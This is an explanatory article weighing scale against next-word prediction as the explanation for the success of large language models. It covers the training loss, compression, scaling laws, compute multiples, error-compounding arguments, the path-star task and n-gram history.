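# Scale or next-word prediction: what explains the success of large language models

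## What is meant by scale and by next-word prediction

Large language models are the text-producing neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers first train them to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, given the words before it. Developers have also made the models much larger. GPT-2, which OpenAI introduced in 2019, had 1.5 billion adjustable numbers. Kimi K3, the largest leading model available to download as of July 2026, has 2.8 trillion. Over the same years, the models went from writing coherent paragraphs to working as agents that write and run code.

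Researchers disagree about whether scale or next-word prediction contributed more to the success of large language models, and the disagreement is partly about evidence and partly about what the words mean. "Scale" can mean the size of the network, the amount of text or the amount of computation. "Next-word prediction" can mean the quantity that training minimizes, or the practice of posing every task as a text to continue. "Contributed more" also has several meanings, so the same person can answer "scale" under one and "prediction" under another without contradiction.

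### Tokens, parameters and the stages of training

A language model processes text as tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, and each token becomes a list of numbers. The model combines these numbers with its parameters, which are its own internal numbers, through multiplication and addition to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. GPT-2 had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. "Next-word prediction" is a loose term for next-token prediction, which researchers also call autoregressive training.

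An explainer from CSET, a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates next-word prediction with the line "Mary had a little lamb". Given "Mary", the model assigns a probability to each possible next word. The training program compares this prediction with the actual next word, "had", and a procedure called backpropagation adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make "had" more probable. The model then predicts the third word from "Mary had". Nobody has to label the data, because the text supplies the right answers. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model.

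A base model is awkward to use. In CSET's example, a prompt introduces a Python function that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and the model continues with working code because code usually follows such an introduction. If the prompt is instead a polite request to write the function, the model will probably not give a useful answer. Developers fix this with post-training, in which they train the model further on examples of good answers, on human preferences or, through reinforcement learning, on rewards. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) says that pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and a further layer, the harness, lets it apply what it knows. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes the harness as the code that wraps around a model, builds its prompts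 and calls outside tools. Each layer contributes to a finished product, so the product's success can't automatically be credited to pretraining.

### The chain rule and the loss

Write a text as a sequence of tokens $x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_n$. The chain rule of probability splits the probability of the whole text into a product of next-token probabilities:

$$p(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

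This is an identity that holds for any distribution over sequences and any order of the tokens, and it assumes nothing about language. Radford, Wu and colleagues write in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, which introduced GPT-2, that it is common to factor language from left to right because it has a natural sequential order. The substantive choice is to train one network to supply all of those conditional probabilities.

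Training needs a number to push down, and that number is the loss, the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the correct token:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

The loss is also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Raschka illustrates it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose, with invented figures, that a model assigns a probability of 0.10 to "I", 0.02 to "really", 0.25 to "like" and 0.01 to "chocolate", each given the words before it. The whole sentence then has a probability of 0.000005. The negative natural logarithms of the four figures are 2.30, 3.91, 1.39 and 4.61. They add up to 12.21, and the loss is their average, 3.05. Raising $e$ to the power of the loss gives a perplexity of about 21, which means that on average the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 21 tokens. If more training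 raises the probability of "chocolate" from 0.01 to 0.04, the loss falls to 2.71 and the perplexity to 15.

The same sum also measures how well the model could compress the sentence. Claude Shannon proved that a good code uses about $-\log_2 p$ bits for something of probability $p$, so a program using this model's probabilities could store the sentence in roughly 18 bits. A better predictor is therefore a better compressor, and some writers use the two words interchangeably.

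The loss does not fall to zero, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) therefore measures how far a model's expected loss is above the lowest loss that any autoregressive model could achieve. The loss also depends on the tokenizer. If another tokenizer splits "chocolate" into two tokens and the sentence's total loss stays at 12.21, the average is taken over five tokens instead of four and drops from 3.05 to 2.44, though the model predicts no better. Radford and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging over a fixed unit, such as the character or the word. Comparisons that skip this step or use different test texts can mislead.

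### The training objective and the task-as-text framing

People who credit "the framing" for the success of language models may mean either of two things. One is the training objective, which is the quantity that training minimises (here, the loss just defined). The other is the task-as-text framing, which presents any task as a text to continue, so that a single predictor can attempt all of them.

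Radford and colleagues express the task-as-text idea in terms of probability. A system built for one task estimates $p(\text{output} \mid \text{input})$. A general system's output must also depend on the task, so it should estimate $p(\text{output} \mid \text{input}, \text{task})$. Earlier researchers often built the task into the model's architecture, for instance with a separate input or output module for each task. With language, one can more simply write the task, the input and the output in sequence as one string. A translation example becomes the instruction to translate to French, followed by the English text and the French text. A reading-comprehension example becomes the instruction to answer the question, followed by the document, the question and the answer.

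Writing tasks as text and training on next-word prediction don't require each other. In 2018 McCann and colleagues trained a single model on many tasks written as text, but they used ordinary supervised training, in which the model was told which symbols were the outputs to predict. The best systems at the time of GPT-2 combined pretraining with a round of supervised training for each task, and a team can do that with next-word prediction as the pretraining objective without ever posing a task as text to continue. So evidence that one text format can serve many tasks is not yet evidence for the next-word objective, since a model trained on a different objective might use the same format.

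Radford and colleagues argue that next-word prediction can teach a model to perform tasks. The supervised objective is the same sum of log-probabilities as the next-word objective, but counted only over the tokens of the answer. A model that gets every conditional probability in the string exactly right also gets those in the answer right, so the best possible next-word predictor is also the best possible translator of the translations in its training text. The argument is sound, but no training run reaches this optimum. In their preliminary experiments, sufficiently large models did learn several tasks this way, though much more slowly than with explicit supervision. They speculated that the result would extend from neatly formatted strings to the open web, where a model with enough capacity would learn to perform the tasks that people happen to demonstrate in writing, because doing so helps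 it predict. Their web text did contain such demonstrations, including a remark that "perfume" sounds better as the French "parfum". Their argument for prediction therefore depends on the model being large enough, which is one reason scale and next-word prediction are hard to separate as explanations.

### Size, data and compute

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, define scale as three factors: the number of parameters $N$, the size of the dataset $D$ and the amount of training compute $C$. Compute here means the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, in FLOP (floating-point operations). A simple rule ties the three together:

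$$C \approx 6ND$$

The six comes from counting. To process one token, the network uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes $2N$ operations. Backpropagation then works out how to adjust the parameters, at roughly twice that cost, $4N$. The total is $6N$ per token, and training repeats it for $D$ tokens. For GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) gives 174.6 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens:

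$$6 \times (1.746 \times 10^{11}) \times (3 \times 10^{11}) \approx 3.14 \times 10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}$$

The three quantities can move in opposite directions. Qwen3-8B, a recent open model, has 8 billion parameters, about a twentieth of GPT-3's count, but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, 120 times as many. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on curating multilingual training data, puts Qwen3-8B's compute at $1.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, more than five times GPT-3's. Whether Qwen3-8B is "bigger" than GPT-3 therefore depends on the quantity being compared, and a claim that scale explains a model's success is incomplete unless it specifies which one.

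In the compute rule, $D$ counts tokens processed, including repeats when a training run goes through the same text more than once. The standard runs of Kaplan and colleagues processed about 131 billion tokens from a dataset of 23 billion, which is nearly six passes. Some newer networks, called mixtures of experts, use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, and for these $N$ should count only the active ones. Trinity Large, for example, has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion per token. The rule also omits part of the compute used by attention, the operation by which a transformer (the standard network design since 2017) relates tokens to one another. For GPT-3 and its smaller versions, the omitted part was typically less than 10% of the total, which matters little when comparing amounts of compute that differ a thousandfold. It matters more when two methods differ by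 a small factor and use different shares of their compute for attention.

### What counts as success

Low loss is the easiest kind of success to measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes most of modern AI as ways of using a predictor trained on a very large corpus, and proposes perplexity as a common measure for developers. OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its base models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed set of text from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures, which show loss falling by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

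Using loss as the only measure of success favours next-word prediction, because next-word training minimises loss. A model trained another way might be just as useful and still have a higher loss.

GPT-2 was notable for its performance on tasks it had not been trained for, which is distinct from its loss. Loss and task scores usually improve together, but they are only loosely related. Radford and colleagues tested GPT-2 on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, and it got 52.66% right. Most of its errors were reasonable continuations that could not end the sentence, so the researchers filtered out very common words such as "the". Accuracy rose to 63.24% without any change to the model's parameters.

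Most people who call these models a success mean that they are useful after post-training, and this usefulness can differ widely from what pretraining loss would suggest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's figures show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. He concludes that the company's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to models that reason at length before answering. Some caution is needed because OpenAI changed its tokenizer during the period and the chart may not correct for it. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, also finds progress that perplexity does not capture. He studied reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download, using their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure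 of capability. He estimates that when the base model's perplexity stays the same, scores rise 52% as fast as the leading open models improve overall, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 75%. If that is right, about half of the recent gain in capability among open models would not show up in pretraining loss.

### Three tests of which factor mattered more

The most demanding test of either factor is whether it was sufficient alone. Researchers can apply this test to next-word prediction by training on that objective with a small model or little compute and seeing what the model can do. The test is harder to state for scale, because nobody can train a network of any size without an objective. "Scale alone" can only mean scale with an objective that wasn't chosen for its merits.

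Something else might also have been able to take the factor's place. To test this for next-word prediction, researchers can keep the text, network and compute the same but train the model on another objective, such as masked-word prediction, where it fills in hidden words from the text on both sides. If the replacement does as well, next-word prediction was one of several workable choices, whatever part it played in the models' actual development. If the replacement does worse, the reason may be that the researchers tuned it less carefully. The test applies to scale too, since better data or a better network design might replace some of the compute.

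Few replacements do exactly as well or fail outright, so it helps to have a measure of degree. The compute multiple is how many times more training compute one method needs than another to reach the same loss. If method X reaches loss $L$ with compute $C_X(L)$ and method Y reaches it with $C_Y(L)$, the multiple is

$$\frac{C_X(L)}{C_Y(L)}$$

*Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) applies this definition to diffusion language models, which learn to restore text after varying amounts of it have been hidden. The paper's basic diffusion model, trained with $10^{20}$ FLOP, reached a loss that next-word prediction reached with 12.8 times less compute. Researchers use the same ratio to measure improvements. *LeRoPE* (2026), which tests a change in how a network encodes the positions of tokens, reports how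 many times as much compute the old design would need to match the new one.

The compute multiple is useful because it measures a method's benefit in units of scale, so the two explanations can be compared on one axis. It is undefined when a method never reaches the target loss at any budget, and it doesn't directly measure usefulness after post-training. It can also change with the size of the run. Wang and colleagues therefore took theirs from within the range they had measured, since beyond it a little noise in the fitted curve would change the ratio a lot.

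If the multiple of 12.8 still held at the size of GPT-3, a diffusion model would need roughly $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to match GPT-3's loss, a little over twice the compute used to train Qwen3-8B. This estimate relies on a large extrapolation, because GPT-3's compute budget was some 3,000 times larger than the one at which Wang and colleagues measured the multiple.

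## The arguments for prediction, for scale and for both together

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist when it built GPT-3, has made statements that support every side of this dispute. In 2022 he called the choice of next-word prediction the real insight of GPT-3. In the same interview he said that GPT-3 also needed enough compute, a suitable network and a belief that larger networks would work better. Three years later he called the period from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. These statements are compatible, but each suggests a different view of what would have happened with another objective or with less compute.

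### What it takes to predict well

In his best-known argument for prediction, Sutskever imagines a system that has read a detective novel up to the last page, where the detective is about to name the culprit and the next word is the name. If the system can narrow it down to two or three suspects, he argues in Clearer Thinking's *What, if anything, do AIs understand?* (2022), a podcast interview, it must have understood something important about the plot. Sutskever also gives a practical reason for training on prediction. Researchers can measure how well a network guesses the next word and work on improving it, whereas they have no direct way to measure understanding.

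In a later interview with the podcaster Patel, he applied the same reasoning to the people who write the text. Their thoughts, feelings and ideas shape what they write, so a model that predicts their words well enough must have captured something of those causes. He answered the worry that a system trained to imitate people can never surpass them by suggesting that such a model might even predict what an imaginary person of far greater ability would write.

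The argument's weak point is the word "enough". Suppose the novel has eight suspects and 100,000 tokens. Moving from an even guess among them to certainty about the culprit saves $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits, which lowers the average loss by 0.00003 bits per token. A model can gain far more by improving its guesses about ordinary words. Perfect prediction would require following the plot, but a real training run may stop long before further gains depend on it.

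Jason Wei, then a researcher at OpenAI, argues from the variety of things a next word can depend on. In Wei's *Some intuitions about large language models*, the word after "The capital of Denmark is" tests knowledge, the last word of a film review tests the reading of sentiment, and the number after "3 + 8 + 4 =" tests arithmetic. Next-word prediction on a large body of text is therefore training on a huge number of tasks at once. Wei treats the loss as a weighted average over them:

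$$L = \sum_i w_i L_i$$

Here $L_i$ is the loss on task $i$ and $w_i$ is its share of the text. If the total falls from 4 to 3, the model may have improved a great deal at arithmetic and not at all at grammar, which it had already mastered. This would explain how loss can fall smoothly while performance on particular tasks improves suddenly.

Wei's examples are good evidence that broad text teaches many skills, but weaker evidence for left-to-right prediction in particular. A model that has to fill the gap in "The capital of ___ is Copenhagen" also needs to know about Denmark, so masked-word prediction should be massively multi-task as well.

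### Prediction as compression

Arithmetic coding turns a predictor into a compressor. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with the string "AIXI", written in an alphabet of only A, I and X.

The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and gives each letter a slice as wide as its probability. The model gives A a probability of 0.45, so A gets the slice from 0 to 0.45. Since the first letter is A, the coder keeps that slice and divides it again. After an A, the model gives probabilities of 0.2 to A, 0.6 to I and 0.2 to X, so I gets the slice from 0.09 to 0.36. Two more letters narrow the interval to between 0.322 and 0.341. The sender then transmits the binary digits 0101010, which identify a range inside that interval. A receiver with the same model can repeat the divisions to recover the letters.

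The message takes 7 bits, against 32 for four ordinary bytes. Much of that saving comes from knowing that only three letters are possible, since a plain code with two bits per letter would take 8. The width of the final interval, about 0.019, is the probability the model gave the whole string, and $-\log_2 0.019$ is about 5.7. The coder never needs more than this figure rounded up, plus one bit. A model that gave the string a higher probability would have left a wider interval and needed fewer bits. Lowering the loss therefore shortens the compressed text.

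This matters to the case for prediction because a compressor can save space only by finding regularities. Delétang and colleagues tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model that DeepMind trained mainly on text. It compressed patches of photographs to less than half their original size, while PNG, a format designed for images, compressed them to 58.5%. It compressed recorded speech to roughly a fifth of its original size, while the audio format FLAC compressed it to 30.3%. Chinchilla could use some of what it had learned from text to find patterns in other kinds of data.

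Those figures exclude the model itself, which the receiver also needs. With the parameters included, Chinchilla's compressed file is about 140 times as large as the original gigabyte. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, found that the parameters also matter for much smaller models. Qwen3-0.6B, which has 600 million parameters, compressed news articles published after its release to 0.80 bits per byte, compared with 2.47 for the standard program zstd. With its parameters counted, the model had to compress about 2.9 gigabytes of such text before it beat zstd.

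Greene describes a way to avoid sending the parameters, called prequential coding. The sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender transmits a batch of text, both sides train on it identically, and they move on to the next batch. The length of the message is the sum of the losses along the way, or the area under the training curve, plus the length of a small program. By this measure a good model is one that learns quickly, so a larger network scores better only if its size helps it learn.

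The link with compression explains what the loss measures, but it doesn't favour next-word prediction over other ways of modelling text. Any compressor can also be turned into a predictor. Delétang and colleagues used gzip, a common compression program, to generate text by giving higher probability to continuations that it could store in less space. The output was gibberish, whereas Chinchilla continued the same Wikipedia article in coherent English. Both systems were predicting what came next, so prediction alone can't explain the difference.

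### A theorem about next-token predictors

Malach (2023) makes a mathematical case for prediction in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*. He proved that for any function a computer can compute efficiently, there is a dataset from which even a linear next-token predictor will learn to approximate it. A linear predictor scores each possible token by a weighted sum of its inputs, so it is a very weak model.

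A small example shows how this is possible. The XOR function takes two bits, $a$ and $b$, and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. No single weighted sum with a cut-off can compute it. But suppose the training text includes an extra token $c$ before the answer $y$, and $c$ is 1 only when both bits are 1. Two linear rules are then enough:

$$c = 1 \text{ if } a + b \geq 2, \qquad y = 1 \text{ if } a + b - 2c \geq 1$$

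Given 1 and 1, the predictor outputs $c = 1$, which makes the second sum 0, so its answer is 0. Given 1 and 0, it outputs $c = 0$, the second sum is 1, and its answer is 1. Each token the predictor outputs becomes an input to its next step, and a long enough chain of simple steps can carry out any efficient computation.

The theorem assumes that the training text spells out those steps. Malach calls the number of intermediate tokens a task requires its length complexity. One of his examples is parity, where the learner must work out whether an unknown subset of $n$ bits adds up to an odd or an even number. Gradient-based methods trained only on the bits and the answer need on the order of $2^n$ steps to learn this. With about $\log n$ intermediate tokens in the text, a linear predictor can learn it efficiently. Malach accepts that text this detailed may be expensive or impossible to get.

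His comparison also changes both the training objective and the data. It sets next-token training on text that includes the intermediate steps against supervised training on answers alone. Malach's proof treats each position in the text as a separate supervised problem, so much of the success seems to come from the written steps. Another objective with access to the same steps might do as well.

Malach's experiment supports this reading. He trained a fairly simple network with 775 million parameters and no attention on four-digit multiplication, with every step of the calculation written out. It got 96.9% of unseen products exactly right, compared with 5.3% for GPT-4. On this narrow task, suitable training text made up for a large difference in scale. A transformer with 70 million parameters got only 72% of the digits right after training on the same text, so the design of the network mattered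 too.

### Do errors compound?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks that generating text one token at a time is a basic flaw. Suppose each new token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer off the set of correct ones. The probability that an answer of $n$ tokens is still correct is then

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1 - e)^n$$

With an error rate of 1% per token, an answer of 200 tokens has only a 13% chance of being right. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, expresses this decay as a half-life of about 70 tokens at an error rate of 1% and about 700 at 0.1%. A model would need an error rate of about seven per million tokens or lower to have an even chance of getting through 100,000 tokens without an error. LeCun still regards large language models as essentially a dead end, according to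 Brown University (2026), and his company AMI Labs has raised over $1 billion to build models of the world from video and other data.

The algebra is correct, but Miranda points out that it rests on three assumptions: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent of one another, and no error can be undone. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. If all of a model's errors fall on the same 20% of problems, it will get the other 80% right however long the answers are.

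Recovery makes an even larger difference. Suppose a model on the right track leaves it with probability $e$ at each step, and a model off the track returns with probability $r$. After many steps, the chance of being on track settles at

$$\frac{r}{r + e}$$

With $e$ at 1% and $r$ at 10%, that is 91%, and it stays there instead of falling towards zero. Models that reason at length can detect a mistake and go back, and an agent that writes code can run it and repair what fails. Miranda therefore proposes comparing models with and without a checker, rather than abandoning next-token generation.

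Even where LeCun's formula holds, it describes only what happens when a model generates text, and it assumes that training has already produced an accurate next-token predictor. This is Bachmann and Nagarajan's main objection to it in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024). If the predictor is accurate, a program that checks its output and backtracks may be able to correct its mistakes. Bachmann and Nagarajan looked for cases where training itself fails to produce an accurate predictor.

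### A path that next-word training fails to find

Their test is a puzzle about a graph shaped like a star. Several arms of equal length lead out from a central node, and the model must give the path from the centre to a goal at the end of one arm. Take a star with node 5 at the centre and two arms:

- 5 → 8 → 2 → 9
- 5 → 3 → 7 → 4

The prompt lists the six connections in random order and gives 5 as the start and 4 as the goal. The correct answer is 5, 3, 7, 4. The puzzle is easy to solve backward from 4, because only one connection leads into 4 and only one leads into 7.

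During training, the model sees the correct answer up to each point and predicts the next token, a procedure called teacher forcing. When it has to predict 7, it has already seen 5 and 3, so it only needs to find the connection that begins with 3 and copy the number at the other end. It can predict 4 the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its trainer.

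The trick fails at the first step, because two connections begin with 5. To choose between them, the model has to trace the path back from the goal. It could have learned about the whole path from the later tokens, but the trick already predicts those well, so the model has to learn the entire backward search from a single token.

At test time the trained model picks an arm at random and then follows it. Bachmann and Nagarajan tried a fine-tuned GPT-2, a smaller GPT-2 trained from scratch, and Mamba, which isn't a transformer. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), a follow-up study, reports that with $D$ arms none of them beat the chance rate of $1/D$, even with only two arms. Training the models to predict several tokens ahead without seeing the earlier part of the answer solved the puzzle in some settings, but not consistently.

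This is a stronger objection than LeCun's because a checker can't recover a plan that the model never learned. It also shows the limits of the chain rule as a defence of next-word prediction, since a perfect next-token predictor for this puzzle exists but training didn't produce it. Still, the puzzle is artificial and the models were small, so the result shows that such failures can happen, but not how often they happen in ordinary text.

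It is also consistent with Malach's theorem. If the training text included the path from the goal back to the start before the answer, every step would be a simple lookup. Next-word training had trouble here because the text left out these steps.

### The case for scale

The best-known argument for scale predates GPT-3 and doesn't mention language models. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019), a founder of reinforcement learning, draws on 70 years of AI research to argue that general methods that make use of computation win in the end, by a large margin. His examples include chess, where massive search beat the world champion in 1997 while most specialists were trying to program human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go about 20 years later, with learning from self-play added to search. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems built on knowledge of words,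 phonemes and the vocal tract. Sutton attributes this pattern to computation getting steadily cheaper. He adds that built-in knowledge helps at first, but progress then levels off, and working on it takes researchers' time away from methods that can use more computation.

These cases support scale over hand-built expertise, but they aren't controlled experiments, because each winning system differed from its rivals in both method and computation. They also don't compare training objectives, so a supporter of next-word prediction could accept the whole essay and add that prediction is the general method that made use of the computation. Sutton himself, however, has since criticised language models.

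Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, made the claim directly about language models soon after GPT-3 appeared. The strong form of the hypothesis, as *The Scaling Hypothesis* (Branwen, 2020) describes it, is that once researchers have a network design that scales, they can simply train larger and larger versions, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge as the easiest way to do well on all the data. Branwen was unimpressed by GPT-3's objective, describing the model as "trained in the dumbest way possible", and took its success as a sign of how much scale alone could do.

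Branwen explains why scale should produce understanding by describing what a model learns at each level of loss. Random guessing gives a loss of 8 bits per character. Learning which letters are common brings this down to about 5, and learning which words exist brings it to between 3 and 4. At around 2 bits, sentences begin to make sense. People reach about 0.7. The remaining gains come from things that are rare and difficult, such as remembering which characters in a story are dead. Even using "he" and "she" correctly improves the average by less than 0.02 bits per character. The small size of these gains is also the weakness of the detective-novel argument, but Branwen treats it as a reason for more scale, because a model makes the valuable last gains only after it has exhausted the easy ones.

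Dataset size matters for a related reason. A network can memorise tens of thousands of sums in less space than it needs for a general method of addition, so memorising is the simpler solution when there is little data. Internet text contains far too many sums to memorise. As the dataset grows, the general method eventually becomes the simplest way to predict them all, and training will tend to find it.

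Branwen admitted that this line of thought had never been convincing on its own. Many methods can learn anything in theory but are useless in practice. The necessary text might not have existed, or the models might have had to be impossibly large. GPT-3 changed Branwen's mind because it was 117 times the size of GPT-2 and its loss was still falling along the expected curve. This is evidence that scale worked, but GPT-2 and GPT-3 had the same objective, so comparing them can't show that the objective was unimportant.

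By late 2025 Sutskever thought this approach was reaching its limits. In Patel's *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever describes pretraining as a recipe that mixes compute and data into a network of a certain size. Companies liked it because it was a low-risk investment that almost guaranteed better results. But the supply of data is finite, and he doubts that a further hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He also thinks models generalise far worse than people do.

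His remarks are about the future and don't cast doubt on the gains from scale between 2020 and 2025. But they do count against the strong scaling hypothesis, which holds that a larger version of the same recipe should be enough.

### Scale under the right conditions

Many people who praise prediction or scale think both matter. Wei writes that scaling is the key reason models learn so many tasks from next-word prediction. In a debate with LeCun reported by The Decoder, the Google DeepMind researcher Adam Brown compared next-word training to evolution, in which a simple rule produces complexity when applied at massive scale.

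On this joint view, scale helps only when several other things are already in place. There are five main ones:

1. **The objective** must keep rewarding a closer match to the data, so that a model never reaches a point where it has nothing left to learn.
2. **The data** must contain structure at every level of difficulty, without so much noise that the harder patterns are unlearnable. It must also resemble what people want from the model. Web text teaches celebrity gossip and the style of internet forums long before it teaches research mathematics.
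3. **The architecture** must be able to represent that structure and stay numerically stable as it grows, with useful training signals reaching most of its parameters.
4. **The optimiser**, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, must keep making progress over a long run. Plain gradient descent tends to do badly on large language models, and researchers had more success with Adam, which sets the size of the adjustment separately for each parameter.
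5. **The infrastructure** must keep thousands of chips working on a single model without hidden faults.

Making a model larger can make a programming error more harmful. For example, an error in the training code might leak information about the token the model is supposed to predict. A small network may be unable to use the leak, so the error goes unnoticed. A larger one learns to use it, so it appears to predict well but fails when it has to generate its own text. A researcher who scaled up a model with such an error would have concluded that scale didn't help, which may partly explain why the field took so long to discover its benefits.

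Next-word prediction meets the first condition well. A model can lower its loss only by giving more probability to the words people wrote, and human writing is nearly inexhaustible. The training signal is also dense. A label that puts a photograph into one of 1,000 categories carries at most about 10 bits for the whole picture, while a single token from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 could carry up to 15.6 bits. The real figure is much lower because English is predictable, but a page supplies hundreds of tokens, and a transformer can train on all of them in parallel.

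Classification is less suitable because a network can often succeed while ignoring most of its input. To tell cats from dogs it may need only the ears, and once it gets the labels right, training does little to make it learn more. Contrastive training, in which a network learns to recognise which items belong together (for instance, two crops of the same photograph), has a similar weakness, since any feature that distinguishes matching pairs from non-matching ones is enough. Adversarial training sets a network that produces fakes against another trained to detect them. In theory the fakes should become indistinguishable from real data, but often one network overpowers the other and learning breaks down.

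The path-finding puzzle complicates this account. A model can lower its next-word loss only by predicting better, but it can predict most tokens with a shallow trick and fail to learn what the text was meant to teach. Masked-word prediction and diffusion also reward detailed knowledge of the text, though masked training scores only the hidden words and diffusion gives a noisier signal. The argument about objectives therefore favours modelling the whole text over answering one question about it, and next-word prediction is only one way to do that.

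Supporters of scale and of the joint view disagree about whether the other conditions are necessary or merely save compute. Sutskever told Clearer Thinking that the older recurrent networks could use about a hundred words of context, while GPT-3 used 2,000, and that training a recurrent network on 2,000 words would have brought no benefit. If he is right, more compute could not have replaced GPT-3's architecture, at least with the training methods of the time. Branwen thinks recurrent networks would probably have worked too, but with more compute, in which case the newer architecture only saved compute.

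The joint view's own weakness is that it can explain almost any result. Its supporters can say that the conditions held whenever a model improves with scale, and that one of them failed whenever it doesn't. The view is testable only if they identify the failing condition beforehand.

It also makes credit hard to divide. Suppose, with invented scores, that a thousandfold increase in compute raises a model with a poor objective from 10 to 15 and a model with a good objective from 12 to 60. Scale adds 5 points with the poor objective and 48 with the good one. The better objective adds 2 points at the lower level of compute and 45 at the higher. Each factor's contribution depends on the other, so neither has a single value to compare.

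### What each view predicts about experiments

The people quoted above didn't present their views as forecasts about controlled experiments, but the views do lead to different expectations.

| Experiment | If prediction is the key | If scale is the key | If scale needs the right conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word training with little compute | Many skills appear early, in a weak form | Little of value until the model is large | Little of value until the model is large |
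| Another objective with the same text, network and compute | Much worse results, even at large scale | A modest handicap that more compute removes | A modest handicap if the objective models the whole text, and an early plateau if it doesn't |
| Next-word training at large scale on unsuitable data | Broad ability still develops | Broad ability still develops | Loss falls, but useful ability lags behind |

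The compute multiple makes the middle row more exact. Let $L_N(C)$ be the loss that next-word prediction reaches with compute $C$, and $L_A(C)$ the loss of an alternative. If scale is what matters, there should be a fixed multiple $k$ such that

$$L_A(C) = L_N(C/k)$$

at every budget. The alternative would then always be $k$ times as expensive and never out of reach. If next-word prediction has a special advantage, $k$ should grow with compute, or the alternative should level off at a loss that next-word prediction can beat. An experiment at a single budget yields one value of $k$ and can't tell these cases apart. Researchers have to repeat the comparison over a wide range of sizes, tuning both methods with equal care each time.

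## Next-word prediction before large neural networks

Researchers were building next-letter and next-word predictors about seventy years before GPT-2. For most of that time, they did it by counting how often sequences of letters or words appeared in text, and by 2007 Google was counting sequences in trillions of words. These systems show what next-word prediction could achieve with a lot of text but without a large neural network.

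### Shannon's guessing game

In 1948 Claude Shannon treated English as a random process in which each letter depends on the ones before it. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each would carry 4.70 bits of information. Accounting for letter frequencies reduces this to 4.14 bits, for pair frequencies to 3.56, and for triple frequencies to about 3.3. Shannon extrapolated to sequences of eight letters and estimated 2.3 bits per letter.

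Nobody had tables for much longer sequences, so Shannon turned to people, who know the statistics of their language without having counted them. *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) describes an experiment in which a person guessed an unfamiliar passage one character at a time. The person got 89 of 129 characters right, and most of the errors came at the start of words and syllables. In another version, the person kept guessing each character until it was right. Of 102 characters, 79 took one guess and 8 took two.

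Suppose someone replaces each letter with the number of guesses it took. A twin who always guessed the same way could recover the passage from those numbers, so they carry the same information as the text. If $q_i$ is the share of letters that took $i$ guesses, the information per letter, $H$, can't exceed

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{27} q_i \log_2 q_i$$

The sum has 27 terms because the space counts as a letter. When the guesser knew the previous 100 letters, the first guess was right 80% of the time and this upper bound came to 1.3 bits, while a separate formula gave a lower bound of 0.6 bits. The samples were small and came from a single book, but *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, a later paper by Mahoney, also suggests a value of 1.1 bits or less. Mahoney adds that predicting text as well as a person is equivalent to solving artificial intelligence, so Sutskever's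 argument from prediction to understanding isn't new either.

Shannon also had people guess backwards, from the end of a passage to its beginning. They found this much harder but scored almost as well, with 66 correct first guesses against 70 when guessing forwards. English is nearly as predictable in reverse, though left-to-right order is more convenient.

### How a counting model works

An n-gram is a sequence of $n$ consecutive tokens. An n-gram model predicts each token from only the $n-1$ tokens before it, and gets the probability by counting:

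$$p(x_t \mid x_{t-n+1}, \ldots, x_{t-1}) = \frac{\text{count}(x_{t-n+1}, \ldots, x_t)}{\text{count}(x_{t-n+1}, \ldots, x_{t-1})}$$

An $n$-gram model built from raw counts has the lowest possible loss on its training text among all models that see only $n-1$ tokens of context. Counting therefore minimizes the same loss as GPT-2's training, but with a far simpler model.

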